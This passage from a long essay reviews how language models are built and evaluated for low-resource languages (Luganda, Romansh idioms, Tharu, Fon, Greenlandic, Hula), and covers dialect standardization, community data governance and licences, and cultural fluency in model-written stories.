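The training record suggests that this score reflects the test more than the model's command of Luganda. Perplexity was still 15.11 at the end of pretraining, then fell to 1.24 within the first 250 steps of instruction tuning on the 510 dialogues, when training began to count only the assistant's replies. Many of those replies are standard, easily predicted responses to greetings. The test set contained only six dialogues.

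The test set may also have been too similar to the training data. Kambale and Sankara checked for overlap by comparing digital fingerprints, which match only when two entries are identical. This check would miss entries in the two sets that have the same answer but whose questions differ by one letter.

A separate test of six questions makes this kind of overlap seem likely. When asked what is important in life, Pearl-Chat gave the expected answer word for word, naming a good life, love for people and honest work. A model composing its own answer would probably have used at least one different word.

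The model also seems to have done more than memorize the dialogues. A version trained only on them, without pretraining, reached a perplexity of 18.42, so the pretraining helped. But these results don't show that Pearl-Chat can write Luganda beyond a narrow range of polite exchanges. A better test would use recent news articles or conversation transcripts from sources not used in training.

Perplexity also depends on the tokenizer, so a lower score doesn't always mean a better model. Suppose two models give a text the same probability, but one makes each word one token and the other splits each word in two. If the first has a perplexity of 16, the second has a perplexity of 4. The scores that Kambale and Sankara report for different vocabulary sizes are therefore not directly comparable. Dividing the text's total log-probability by the number of words or characters, instead of tokens, would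 solve this.

### Results in smaller languages

There is much less evidence for languages with even less text. In 2026, the Conference on Machine Translation ran a contest that included five languages of north-eastern India with "very limited training data": Bodo, Kokborok, Karbi, Nagamese and Tagin. According to an advertising feature in Mint, a company called VoxNexus scored best on all six automatic measures for translating four of them into English.

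This suggests that developers can make progress with very little text, but winning a contest doesn't show that the translations are good enough to use. A system that translates Karbi into English also has to interpret Karbi but not write it. To help a Karbi speaker write a letter in Karbi, a system must choose the right words and endings itself.

Back-translation can improve translation from English into the small language. A developer takes ordinary text in the small language, has a system translate it into English, and uses the resulting pairs to train a system that translates from English. The English may contain mistakes, but the new system learns to produce sentences that people wrote. Kambale and Sankara cite work by Kimera and colleagues (2025) in which back-translation improved translation between English and Luganda by more than 10 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures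 overlap with a human translation. The method still needs a reasonable amount of ordinary text in the small language.

Collecting more data is slower, but it may be unavoidable. Common Crawl reports that the African Languages Lab has assembled 19 billion tokens of text and speech in 40 African languages. The Lab argues that the main obstacle is a lack of data, not model size. Common Crawl agrees, though as a supplier of data it has some interest in that conclusion. The collection averages under 500 million tokens per language, compared with 5.28 billion for the Yiddish project, and the smaller languages probably have far less than the average.

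Small models can also do well when developers choose the data carefully. *Towards Model as a Library* (Fendji, 2026) cites InkubaLM, a model for five African languages that matched or beat much larger models on tasks in those languages. With 400 million parameters, InkubaLM is still nearly 50 times the size of Pearl-Chat.

### Tools that recognise a few words

Some languages have too little text for any of these methods, and some have almost no writing. For them, Fendji proposes speech tools that recognise a short list of words and never generate sentences. In an agricultural survey, for instance, farmers may answer questions about which crop they planted, in which season, and whether they used fertilizer. Each question has only a few possible answers, so the tool only has to recognise the words used in those answers.

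To add a word, speakers record it about 5 to 10 times. A speech model already trained on many languages converts each recording into a list of numbers, and the tool stores the average. When someone answers a question, the tool converts the answer the same way and compares it with the stored averages. It accepts the closest match if the similarity is above a set threshold and otherwise rejects the answer. Adding a word requires no retraining or internet connection, so a field worker could add the local name of a crop in minutes.

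A survey with 25 possible answers would need at most 250 short recordings. Fendji estimates that the whole system would take up at most about 200 kilobytes and could run on a cheap phone. Many organisations already use digital forms with fixed lists of answers, and he suggests converting these automatically so that people who can't read could complete them by speaking.

Fendji has not yet built a working version or measured its accuracy. As he points out, the tool can't invent an answer as a language model can, because it returns only words that speakers have recorded. But it can still choose the wrong one. If someone says "beans" and the tool records "maize", the survey is as wrong as if the tool had made up the answer. Numbers are also difficult, because nobody can record every quantity in advance. And the speech model may not distinguish sounds that matter in the new language if they were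 rare in the languages it was trained on.

The tool doesn't write text, so it can't replace a speaker's phrasing with its own, although someone must still decide which dialect's words go on the list. It also can't help someone write a story or a letter. Fendji would send those requests to a separate language model, which would also need text to learn from.

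## Does training keep a language's varieties or fix one of them?

The Slovene and Luganda projects treated each language as a single thing for a model to learn. But a model trained on whatever text exists may learn only the best-documented variety. People could then use the model without switching to a dominant language, but their own language would become more uniform. This could happen with the six Hakka dialects.

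### How one form came to stand for Romansh

Romansh has 40,000 to 60,000 speakers in the Swiss canton of Graubünden and five regional written forms, called idioms: Sursilvan, Sutsilvan, Surmiran, Puter and Vallader. Speakers of one idiom often can't understand another. "I didn't say that", for example, is *Quei hai jeu buca detg* in Sursilvan and *Que nu d'heja dit* in Puter. In the 1980s, the linguist Heinrich Schmid constructed a sixth form, Rumantsch Grischun, by comparing the idioms and choosing the forms that the most speakers would understand. It is nobody's natural speech. *Expanding the WMT24++ Benchmark with Rumantsch Grischun, Sursilvan, Sutsilvan, Surmiran, Puter, and Vallader* (Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues, 2025) reports that most Romansh speakers learn to write only their own idiom and have at most a passive knowledge of Rumantsch Grischun.

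But the canton and the federal government publish in Rumantsch Grischun, so that form dominates the text developers can easily collect. Earlier translation systems learned from press releases and laws, which exist in both German and Rumantsch Grischun. One commercial translator, Supertext, officially supported only this form of Romansh in 2025. *Does mBERT understand Romansh?* (2023), a study of a multilingual model, uses "Romansh" to mean Rumantsch Grischun alone. Religious text can have the same effect, as the Fon and Luganda collections suggest.

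Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues describe a translator for all six forms of Romansh in *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor* (2026). They gathered about 140 million words of Romansh, including newspapers, schoolbooks and plays in the idioms, but about two-thirds of the words came from sources that contain only Rumantsch Grischun.

Cleaning the text can narrow it further. The researchers discarded translated pairs if fewer than half of the Romansh words appeared in a Romansh dictionary. This threshold is lenient, since dictionaries for the six forms covered 84 to 90 percent of the words in human-written text. A stricter threshold would probably remove casual messages first, because people who type the way they speak use more spellings missing from dictionaries.

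People who judge a model's output can also favour a standard. Under the project's guidelines, raters had to give a Vallader text with many Puter phrases at most 2 points out of 6 for fluency, and count a Sutsilvan word in a Sursilvan text as an error. This suits the project's aim of keeping the idioms apart, but the idioms are standards too. Written Sursilvan, for instance, mainly represents the dialects between the towns of Disentis and Ilanz. Someone who grew up with two idioms might naturally write a mixture that these raters would mark down. The researchers used the ratings only to compare systems, but a developer who trained a model on them would teach it to avoid such mixtures.

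### What the models wrote

Vamvas and colleagues tested which form of Romansh a model produces by having it translate German into each of the six forms and comparing every result with human translations in all six. They measured the overlap with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100. When asked for Sutsilvan, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced text that scored 10.6 against the Sutsilvan translation and 22.0 against the one in Rumantsch Grischun. Its Surmiran was also closer to Rumantsch Grischun than to human Surmiran, and its Puter was closer to Vallader, a neighbouring idiom with more speakers, than to human Puter.

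Newer models do better. Gemini 3 Pro's output was closest to the requested form in all six cases, though by less than one point for Sutsilvan. When asked for Sutsilvan, Gemini 3.7 Flash still wrote text that was closer to Rumantsch Grischun.

The researchers then trained a much smaller translation model, a version of NLLB, on existing pairs of German and Romansh texts. They tried two ways of adding pairs. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash translated German text into Romansh. In the other, it translated human-written Romansh into German. The amounts of training data were similar. The table gives the BLEU scores for translation from German.

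| Requested form | Gemini 3 Pro | Small model, existing pairs only | With machine-written Romansh added | With human-written Romansh added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumantsch Grischun | 45.3 | 35.9 | 41.4 | 48.1 |
| Sursilvan | 37.1 | 29.4 | 30.4 | 44.3 |
| Vallader | 36.1 | 26.0 | 29.4 | 44.3 |
| Puter | 34.7 | 31.0 | 24.6 | 44.8 |
| Surmiran | 27.1 | 25.3 | 18.5 | 42.3 |
| Sutsilvan | 17.3 | 29.2 | 12.1 | 40.6 |

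Training on machine-written Romansh improved results for the three forms with the most text and worsened them for the other three. A program that distinguishes the six forms classified only 17 percent of Gemini's Sutsilvan samples as Sutsilvan. The researchers relabeled the samples according to this program before training, so wrong labels can't fully explain the worse results. The words were also often wrong. Only about 58 percent of those in the supposed Sutsilvan appeared in a Sutsilvan dictionary, compared with 88.5 percent in text written by people.

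Training on human-written Romansh improved all six forms, including Rumantsch Grischun, so the model learned to write the idioms better without getting worse at the shared form. The method, back-translation, works here because Gemini understands Romansh much better than it writes it. Translating the whole collection into German cost about $315.

Native speakers also compared the systems without knowing which was which. They rated the small model's sentences more fluent than Gemini 3 Pro's in 63 percent of comparisons and less fluent in 15 percent. Part of this margin must come from the instruction to penalize mixing. But the speakers also found the small model's translations more accurate, though they agreed with one another less about accuracy than fluency.

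### Bootstrapping Tharu

Unlike Romansh, which has newspapers, schoolbooks and dictionaries in its idioms, Tharu has hardly any text online and no standard spelling. About 1.7 million people speak it in the lowlands of Nepal and northern India, and its main dialects are Rana, Dangaura and Kochila. In *TharuChat*, Panth and Maiti (2026) describe a way to start with almost no text. In this method, which they call bootstrapping, a large model drafts text, speakers check it, and the checked text is used to train a small model.

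Panth and Maiti first gave Gemini 2.5 Pro rules of Rana grammar, children's stories and folk tales, and told it how Rana and Dangaura differ. Gemini then wrote questions and answers about farming, citizenship papers, festivals and other parts of rural life. Its drafts often combined Tharu words with Hindi grammar, mixed Rana and Dangaura endings in one sentence, or included phrases from Awadhi and Bhojpuri, two neighbouring languages. Checkers rewrote obvious Hindi sentence structures and standardized vocabulary where they could, but left some of the dialect mixing because people in the region also mix dialects. Panth and Maiti don't report how many people did the checking or how much they changed. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on 3,116 of the question-and-answer pairs.

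About 70 percent of the data is Rana, 20 percent Dangaura and 10 percent Kochila or other dialects. Panth and Maiti say the folk tales they had for prompting Gemini were in Rana. Starting with the tales they had therefore largely determined which dialect the model would learn. They warn that the model may answer a Dangaura question in Rana. In one of their examples, an explanation of cash machines, it used a plural verb form characteristic of Rana. But they did not test the dialects separately, so we don't know how often a Dangaura speaker would get a Rana answer.

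Panth and Maiti see the mixture as an advantage because, they argue, the model has learned a common "Pan-Tharu" that speakers of different dialects can understand. Their example is *sakat hun* ("can"), which they consider intelligible to both Rana and Dangaura speakers. One phrase is weak evidence, and they don't report asking speakers of each dialect what they understood. Schmid compared the Romansh idioms before choosing his forms, whereas the mix of dialects in this common Tharu depends on which stories happened to be available.

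The main result is that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text, fell from above 88 before training to 2.88 afterwards. Panth and Maiti measured it on 390 pairs held out of training. They name no separate source for these pairs, which presumably came from the same process as the rest. If so, the lower perplexity means that the small model has become good at predicting Gemini's corrected Tharu. The test pairs would share the training pairs' topics, question-and-answer layout and remaining mistakes. Where the checkers missed a Hindi construction that Gemini often uses, the small model would score better by predicting it.

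The first 779 pairs brought perplexity down to 6.42, which suggests much of the gain came from learning the general look of the answers. After that, each quarter of the data helped only about half as much as the one before, although Panth and Maiti call the improvement linear. Their comparison of 2.88 with the scores of models in well-resourced languages means little, because perplexity depends on the text and the tokenizer.

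A more informative test would use recorded conversations that Gemini had no part in, with separate scores for Rana, Dangaura and Kochila. Low scores on all three would support the claim about Pan-Tharu, while a low score on Rana alone would mean the model had mostly learned one dialect.

### Extracting text from commercial models

Panth and Maiti gave Gemini grammar rules and stories, whereas Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026), in *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data*, tested how much text commercial models produce from prompts alone. They wrote 150 English prompts for texts such as folktales, recipes, news items and market conversations. They sent each prompt to GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, asking once for Hausa, which has about 80 million speakers, and once for Fon, for a total of 600 requests.

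A text counted as usable if it had at least 20 tokens and an automatic classifier identified it as being in the right language. GPT-4o Mini produced about 155 usable words per request in Hausa and 57 in Fon, while Gemini produced 25 and 1.4. All the usable text from GPT-4o Mini, around 23,000 words of Hausa and 8,600 of Fon, cost less than ten cents.

The Fon texts are much more doubtful than the Hausa texts. The classifier recognized all of GPT-4o Mini's Hausa texts as Hausa but only 53 percent of its Fon texts as Fon. It most often labeled the rejected Fon texts from either model as English, Yoruba or French. With stricter prompts, such as ones that told the model to describe a concept in other Fon words if it didn't know the right one, the classifier accepted 88 percent of GPT-4o Mini's Fon texts.

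But the stricter prompts also seem to have narrowed the vocabulary. The Fon texts they produced averaged 78 words, 32 of them distinct, while the poems and stories averaged 90 words, 50 of them distinct. Some of the stricter prompts prescribed particular words or a length, which may account for part of the gap. Even so, a developer who keeps only the cleanest text could end up with a less varied sample of the language.

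No speaker of either language checked the results. This matters especially for Fon, in which tone marks distinguish words such as *kó* ("harvest") and *kò* ("build"). GPT-4o Mini used such marks in nearly all its Fon texts, but Adjovi and colleagues counted them without checking whether they were correct. The classifier also has only one label for each language, so it can't show which dialects the models wrote. The researchers present the work as exploratory and recommend that native speakers check the text before anyone relies on it.

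They did not train a model on the text, so its value for training is unknown. The Romansh experiment gives reason for caution because adding machine-written text made the model worse at the smallest varieties. A commercial model also can't supply dialect words it never learned.

### Machine translation in small Wikipedias

Machine-translated text is already common on the Yiddish web, and it can also enter training data through small Wikipedias. Wikipedia is a common source of text for small languages, and the Romansh collection includes 2.8 million words from it, all in Rumantsch Grischun. An MIT Technology Review investigation, cited in Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026), found that sites used to improve how well models handle small languages contain many machine translation errors.

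Greenlandic Wikipedia is an extreme case. In September 2025, the Wikimedia Language Committee, which decides whether to open or close language editions, accepted a proposal to close it. In an explanation reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, the committee said that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in twenty years. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Some of the nonsense came from early experimental translators and, more recently, from tools such as Google Translate. A single administrator with academic expertise in Greenlandic had been finding and deleting it. The committee concluded that the site could harm the language, and allowed any remaining content to move to the Incubator, where Wikimedia hosts trial editions.

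Closing the site keeps bad Greenlandic away from readers, and perhaps out of future training data, but it also leaves the language without a full Wikipedia. Basque editors have had a better experience with translation tools. At the Wikimedia movement's 2026 conference in Paris, Basque Wikipedian Kepa Sarasola credited these tools with helping minority-language editions grow, according to the movement's blog, Wikimedia Diff. Editors can choose which parts of an article to translate and which to write from scratch. At the same conference, the Wikimedia Foundation's Pau Giner described a translation service that supports 200 languages.

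The contrast suggests that the number of people able to correct the output matters as much as the quality of the translator. A group of Basque editors can replace a stiff or foreign phrase before it spreads, while one person had to catch every problem in Greenlandic. Editors won't necessarily preserve dialects, though, because an encyclopedia generally aims for consistent language, and they may replace regional words with standard ones.

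### The case for a shared form

A small language needs some standardization to have schoolbooks, dictionaries and laws. A school can't print a different textbook for every village, and a government is more likely to publish in a minority language if it needs only one version. The canton and the federal government use Rumantsch Grischun as that version. *Does mBERT understand Romansh?* lists official recognition and legal protection among the reasons language technology researchers have given so much attention to such a small language.

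A shared spelling also helps a model learn. If people spell a word in five ways, a small collection of texts contains fewer examples of each spelling, and the tokenizer may split them differently. Sutsilvan shows how a standard can protect a variety. It had no established written form until Giuseppe Gangale led the creation of one in the 1940s, and it had only about 1,000 speakers in 2000. The translator could learn to write Sutsilvan because schoolbooks and a dictionary existed for it. If Sutsilvan had no standard of its own, a model would probably have had little to learn from except other varieties of Romansh.

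Panth and Maiti make a related argument for Tharu, that an imperfect mixed collection is better than none because there isn't time to wait for perfect data when a language is endangered. This is reasonable if the model lets people do things in Tharu that they otherwise couldn't. It is a weaker defence of leaving the dialects unlabeled. Labeling them would take the checkers some extra work, but it would let developers measure each dialect's coverage and add text where it is missing.

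A shared form causes more trouble when it displaces the others. Rumantsch Grischun's supporters introduced it as a complement to the idioms, and it met heavy resistance when schools began using it instead of them to teach children to read and write. A machine translator that can write all six forms could ease this conflict. The canton could keep publishing its laws in Rumantsch Grischun, and a reader could translate them into Sutsilvan. Vamvas and colleagues have so far tested translation only between Romansh and German, and leave translation between forms of Romansh for later work.

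## Who controls the data, and do speakers use the language more?

Developers trained the Romansh translator largely on newspapers, schoolbooks and other existing texts. A developer who wants everyday conversation or a dialect that nobody prints has to ask speakers, who can refuse or set conditions.

At a workshop in Jakarta in November 2026, Wikipedia contributors from Indigenous communities in Indonesia, Malaysia and Timor-Leste joined activists and academics to act out such a request. In the exercise, a technology company visits a village and offers to preserve its language with AI in return for stories, recordings and photographs. According to Diff's *WACANA Connecting Indigenous Knowledge, AI, and Wikimedia Movement* (2026), the participants did not accept at once but asked who would control the information, how speakers would benefit, and what would happen if someone shared sacred knowledge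 without permission.

### What a community can decide

Sharing a recording is the hardest decision to reverse. Once the recording is public, anyone can copy it, and a developer who has trained a model on it can't remove it from the model the way one deletes a file. A community that is unsure can wait and still share the recording later.

A community can also release some material and keep the rest closed. Another exercise in Jakarta asked participants which traditions they would share openly, which needed permission and which should stay private. Knowledge that one community thought suitable for the public could be sacred in another, so a collector can't use the same list of forbidden topics in every village. The conditions for sharing also have to stay attached to each recording, because the person who reuses it in ten years will probably never meet the person who made it.

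Reusing data requires a separate agreement. A woman who reads out words for a school dictionary hasn't necessarily agreed to let a company build a synthetic voice from her recordings. Someone must also decide who corrects mistakes and whose dialect counts as correct. Members of a community won't always agree on these questions.

Large collection projects handle these choices differently. Google funds Project Vaani, which aims to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district of India, partly to capture dialects. The Mozilla Data Collective runs a platform where communities upload data on terms they set. Its chief executive, E.M. Lewis-Jong, told the Associated Press that the "original sin" of many AI tools was training on language data scraped from the internet. Her remark appears in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, a September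 2026 report on a new coalition of 60 partners, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation.

### Principles and licences

Indigenous nations in Canada have claimed rights over their data since 1998. They set these rights out as the OCAP principles of ownership, control, access and possession (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026, *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*). Possession matters separately from ownership because a community that legally owns its recordings still depends on whoever runs the server where they are stored.

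The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) cover similar ground for Indigenous peoples everywhere. Principles like these are not binding by themselves, and a company that ignores them breaches a contract only if the contract includes them.

The Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media wrote the Kaitiakitanga licence, named after a Māori concept of guardianship. Under its legal terms, the broadcaster is the guardian of the data rather than its owner, and outsiders need permission to use the data. An ordinary open licence lets anyone use the data as long as they keep to the conditions. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL), designed for African data, is closer to the open model, but it gives users in developing countries freer terms than users in rich countries, who must give the community something in return.

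*The Esethu Framework* (Rajab and colleagues, 2025) also aims to return some of the benefit to the people who supply the data. As a trial, Rajab and colleagues released a collection of isiXhosa speech under their own licence. IsiXhosa is an official language of South Africa, used in schools, government and media. A council of elders might speak for everyone in a village, but it is much less obvious who could speak for all isiXhosa speakers.

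Marivate (2026), in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, groups all four as attempts to let communities keep ownership of their linguistic heritage and decide how others use it. In practice, they differ mainly in what happens when a company never contacts the community. Under the Kaitiakitanga licence, the company has no right to the data. Under NOODL, it may use the data without asking but may owe something for it. Under CARE, the community has a good argument but no legal claim.

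A licence is also hard to enforce. A program that gathers web pages may collect recordings without checking the terms, and outsiders can rarely prove from a finished model that it was trained on a particular recording. Even with proof, a community of ten thousand people is unlikely to sue a foreign company over a breach. Keeping sensitive recordings off the public web probably protects them better than any licence.

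### How much data is enough?

The Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), which wants everyone to be able to use the internet in their own language, has tried to connect these questions of control to the more technical question of what a language needs before AI tools can support it. Its Minimum Viable Dataset working group, made up of specialists in AI, linguistics, Indigenous data governance and cultural preservation, published its report in 2026.

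CODI's *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI*, the announcement of the report, lists three findings: a system can translate a language without representing its speakers' culture and knowledge, every language should have a path into AI that its community chooses, and good data is not enough without cultural representation and community governance. The framework leaves communities to decide what to build. It is meant to help them find out how well AI represents their language now, what data each kind of tool would require, and how to protect ownership and consent in the process.

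The group's correspondence gives a better idea of how this might work. Vergnolle (2026), in *MVD Progression Roadmap*, passed on a proposal by another member, Grant McNulty, in which a community begins by choosing one of three targets:

| Target | What people could do with it |
|---|---|
| Search and discovery | Find material in the language and check its spelling |
| Responsive tools | Translate, turn speech into text, ask questions |
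| Generative AI | Have a model write in the language |

The community would then look up the minimum requirements for that target in data, governance and cultural quality, compare them with what it has, and work on what is missing. Vergnolle suggested that communities instead assess their language first and then choose a target. With McNulty's order, people who only want a searchable dictionary would not spend years collecting conversations for a chatbot. Vergnolle's order would keep communities from choosing a target that is far out of reach.

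Two months before the report came out, the meaning of its targets was still unsettled. In *Please review MVD Final Report v4 by 03 June 2026*, a note sent with a late draft, Vergnolle asked whether the targets described a language's present situation or set thresholds for particular tools. She also asked whether the comparison between needs and resources covered only governance or also culture.

McNulty's proposal left the minimum amounts of data as placeholders. Any single number would probably mislead, because the same amount of text is much more useful when developers can build on an existing model, as they did for Slovene, than when they start from nothing. CODI plans to turn the framework into a practical toolkit next. No one can know whether it will give communities better tools or more control until they have used it.

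### Who does the work?

All of these plans need people who know the language very well, and few people do. Marivate argues that developers can now build models faster than communities can check them, because judging a chatbot's answer takes more than the ability to read it. The Gates Foundation, which convened the new coalition, gives an example from Malawi. If a pregnant woman says that her waters have broken, a model trained on unrepresentative data might translate this into English as she has "thrown away water". The English is grammatical, so only somebody who knows the original expression would realize that the patient needs a midwife.

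Marivate's figures show that language models are tested on few of the world's languages. Fewer than 80 of Africa's 2,144 languages appear in any benchmark, a standard test of what models can do. A large collection for Southeast Asia covers 36 of some 1,300 Indigenous languages, one benchmark for South Asia covers 29 of about 800, and benchmarks for the Americas together cover fewer than 25 of over 1,000. Each share is below 4 percent, but the Asian figures each describe a single project and may leave out languages that other projects cover.

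Developers often ask communities for long hours of this work without paying them properly, crediting them or giving them a say in the resulting model. Marivate also cites research by Okolo on poorly paid workers in Africa who filter harmful material and rate answers for AI companies elsewhere. Their underpayment is a separate problem from that of volunteers who work on their own language in their free time and may later find that a company sells the result.

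Marivate discloses that he has worked in African language technology for years. His paper is a selective review and doesn't count annotators, so it doesn't show how large the shortage is in any particular language. But the projects described so far fit his account. No speaker checked the Fon text from commercial models, and one administrator had to clean up the Greenlandic Wikipedia.

Community control of data creates extra work. Someone has to explain the project, hold meetings, record the conditions and answer requests for reuse, and in a small language this will often fall to the same few people who could be correcting the text. Marivate acknowledges that good governance takes time and slows data collection. I think the extra work and delay are justified for ceremonial songs, but perhaps not for every routine sentence, such as one about the weather.

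### Checking models in Hawaiian schools

Communities can also check a model, even if they had no part in building it. Public schools in Hawai'i must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and many teachers already use AI to prepare lessons. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports on four workshops in which 22 public school educators on O'ahu described cultural errors they had encountered and sketched tools for catching them.

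The paper reproduces a ChatGPT answer in which Hawaiians welcome Captain Cook, tensions grow, and he dies in 1779. The answer leaves out his attempt to kidnap the island's ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought. Zhao and colleagues also cite earlier findings that models mistranslate traditional stories and omit the 'okina, a mark used in Hawaiian spelling.

The educators wanted tools that would identify the sources of an answer, show whether it followed a Western account or Native Hawaiian experience, and flag problems. Many AI products already link to sources, but the educators wanted to trace the knowledge's genealogy, which is central to Hawaiian practice. A link to a travel site, for example, may not show that the site took a story from an older book, which took it from a missionary.

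Zhao and colleagues conclude that communities, rather than isolated users, should check models. A single teacher may not know whether an unfamiliar version of a story is wrong or comes from another island. But the workshops produced designs rather than working tools, and Zhao and colleagues warn that these designs may not suit other places. Teachers also have little time to check models. A community that finds an error in a commercial model can warn its members, but it depends on the company to fix the error.

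### Sovereignty or extraction?

Companies have noticed the demand for control and now sell "sovereign" data centres, cloud services and language models to governments and communities, as Yew and colleagues describe. This lets the seller define what "sovereign" means. A company might store a community's recordings inside the country and call the arrangement sovereign, while keeping the model, the technical knowledge and the income for itself.

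Yew and colleagues compare this with oil production in the Middle East in the 20th century, when local governments signed agreements giving foreign companies exclusive rights to land. They admit the comparison is imperfect. Oil companies came openly to buy a resource, whereas AI companies present themselves as providing one, which can make it harder to see what they take in return. The history is a reason to read contracts closely, but it doesn't show that any particular language project is exploitative. Yew and colleagues recommend measuring how much technology changes hands and tracing where data goes, which would help show whether a project is exploitative. In the Jakarta exercise, the villagers could have asked whether they would get a copy of the model and whether anyone in the village would learn to run it.

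Tech Policy Press' *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing* makes a related complaint about projects that never mention sovereignty. It calls the belief that more data amounts to inclusion a "dataset fallacy", because this leaves out who decides how a language is represented and who suffers when the system fails. The Gates coalition hopes to reach more than 3 billion people in five years, but when it was announced, its members were still working out how to govern it.

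People who prefer open data make a serious argument that if a community closes its data, the most widely used models will learn little from it, and speakers who want help with a form or a school assignment will turn to a dominant language. India's government has taken the open approach with Bhashini, its language technology programme. In *AI's English Problem*, Kumar and Mukherjee (2026), both consultants to Bhashini, credit it with over 350 open-source models and 4,500 training datasets, and say that several government services already use its models. These totals don't show how well the models work or how many people rely on them.

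The strongest argument for openness is that withholding good text doesn't keep a language out of a model. Developers will still collect whatever is on the web, and the model then writes the language badly. Marivate also notes that large amounts of African text sit in paper archives or unusable file formats, where they help neither the community nor anyone else. Adebara coined the term "language data flaring" for this waste, after the gas that oil companies burn off.

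But publishing data doesn't oblige a company to use it, and a company that uses it may give a small language very little weight in training. So a community can give up control and still get a poor model. Deciding by type of material makes more sense than opening or closing all the data in a language. News, recipes and ordinary conversation that the speakers have agreed to publish could do a lot of good in widely used models. Restricted ceremonial knowledge would add little to a model's grammar, and the harm from releasing it could be permanent.

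### Archived or used?

Even a well-governed collection may not lead anyone to speak the language more. In *Digital Language Death* (2013), András Kornai distinguished languages that people use online from languages that are only documented there. A language can have a digital dictionary and hours of recordings while its speakers text one another in another language. Joshua Fishman, who studied how communities reverse language decline, considered it most important that parents pass the language on to their children at home. In his view, schools and media could support this but not replace it.

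The Conversation describes Vavanagi, a platform for documenting Hula, a language with around 10,000 speakers in Papua New Guinea. Community members designed and run it, and they used AI tools to help write the code. That work required no knowledge of Hula, so the tools could not introduce their own version of the language. More than 80 users have contributed over 12,000 translations between English and Hula, and elders review the language. The community hopes eventually to build a translation app.

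Health educators use Tulun, a translation tool for Tetun, to translate training material. Tetun is the main language of Timor-Leste and has just over a million speakers. A local organisation, Maluk Timor, helped build Tulun, and its staff keep their own list of approved terms and phrases, which the AI model uses when it translates. This lets them decide which term the model should use for a disease, for example, although they don't own or control the model itself. In South Sudan, Alier Makoi Achuoth used AI to help build a Dinka–English dictionary in which speakers translate words and verify their meanings. Dinka has about 5 million speakers but little presence online.

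These are real achievements, especially for communities that could never have hired a team of software engineers. An article in The Conversation predicts that such tools will probably become the best representation of minority languages online. Vavanagi's leader, Bri Olewale, contributed to the article, so it is not an independent assessment.

The figures for Vavanagi count contributions rather than use of the language. Its 80 users have supplied an average of about 150 translations each, but a handful of enthusiasts could have supplied most of these, and the users make up less than 1 percent of Hula speakers. If they mostly translate English sentences, the collection may contain little of what Hula speakers would say unprompted, and an app trained on it could pick up English phrasing, as the Slovene model seems to have done.

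Young people are also shifting from Hula to Tok Pisin, a creole spoken across Papua New Guinea, and not directly to English. An app that translates between English and Hula could help a teenager read a health leaflet, but it has no obvious effect on which language she speaks with her friends. Working on the platform with her grandmother might lead her to speak Hula more often, by making her better at it or prouder of it. Counting translations would not measure this plausible benefit.

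To find out, researchers would have to record the language that families use at home and in messages before the tool arrives, and again a year or two later. They would also need the same records from similar villages without the tool. Without that comparison, a tool that slowed a language's decline could look like a failure, because people may still use the language less than before. None of the three projects reports such figures.

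Surveys of internet access don't show whether speakers use their language more. In CODI's *Global Web* (2026), more than half of the local organisations surveyed said that the communities they serve cannot effectively navigate the internet in their own language. CODI calls this a baseline, so a later survey could show whether access has improved. But the organisations answered on behalf of the speakers, and people who can use a language online may still prefer another.

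Sometimes the main obstacle is social or political rather than technical. Global Voices' *Four villages in Tibet have a lot to tell us about AI* (2024) discusses Manegacha, whose speakers cannot organise to defend their rights because China restricts civil society. It argues that AI cannot solve the material, social and political problems that endanger languages. CODI's announcement, by contrast, claims that its working group has researched "what it takes to prevent a language from disappearing in an AI-enabled world". It is surely too much to expect a dataset to do that for Manegacha. Hula speakers are in a better position because they can run their own platform and present it on national radio, but they will still need their children to want to speak Hula.

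## Does knowing about a culture make a model write like its members?

If a community shares its recipes, proverbs and wedding customs with developers, a model with access to them may answer more questions about the culture correctly. To write a story that a member of the community could have written, the model also needs, for example, a sense of which dish belongs to an ordinary weekday and which details a local wouldn't mention. In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) distinguish propositional knowledge, meaning facts about a culture, from cultural fluency, the ability to write like someone who has lived in it.

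Models can have considerable knowledge of a culture without writing much like its members. In the Indian project mentioned earlier (*TALES*; Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025), 108 people marked cultural errors in stories that six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote about places those people knew well. Of the 540 stories, 88 percent contained at least one error. The researchers then turned the errors into separate questions. Models answered an average of 76.9 percent of these correctly in English and 59.8 percent in Indian languages, so they often seem to have had the right fact without using it. The comparison is rough, because the 88 percent includes slips of grammar and logic, and an average across models doesn't show whether each model could answer the questions drawn from its own mistakes.

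Some of the faults involve no factual error. In discussions before the main test, one participant objected to a story about Amritsar because one meal included both *rajma chawal* (beans with rice) and *sarson ka saag* (mustard greens). Both dishes are typical of the region, but people don't usually eat them together. Another participant summed up the stories by saying, "I would say the writer is not from India".

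Counting errors can also make bland stories look better. Stories in the Indian languages with the least text had about four times as many errors as English stories, mostly linguistic ones, but only half as many cultural inaccuracies, because they mentioned fewer dishes, clothes and customs that could be wrong. More cultural detail doesn't necessarily make a story worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro included the most detail and got the smallest share of it wrong. Readers gave its stories 4.1 out of 5 for relatability, while no other model scored above 3.3.

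### Looking up facts while writing

Retrieval gives a model facts when it answers, without further training. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested two versions. For the first, they built a knowledge base from four existing collections.

| Collection | Contents | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| CultureAtlas | Summaries of Wikipedia articles | 239,376 |
| Cube | Names of dishes, landmarks and art forms | 198,896 |
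| CultureBank | Descriptions of customs, taken from TikTok and Reddit | 22,990 |
| SeeGULL | Stereotypes about nationalities | 6,871 |

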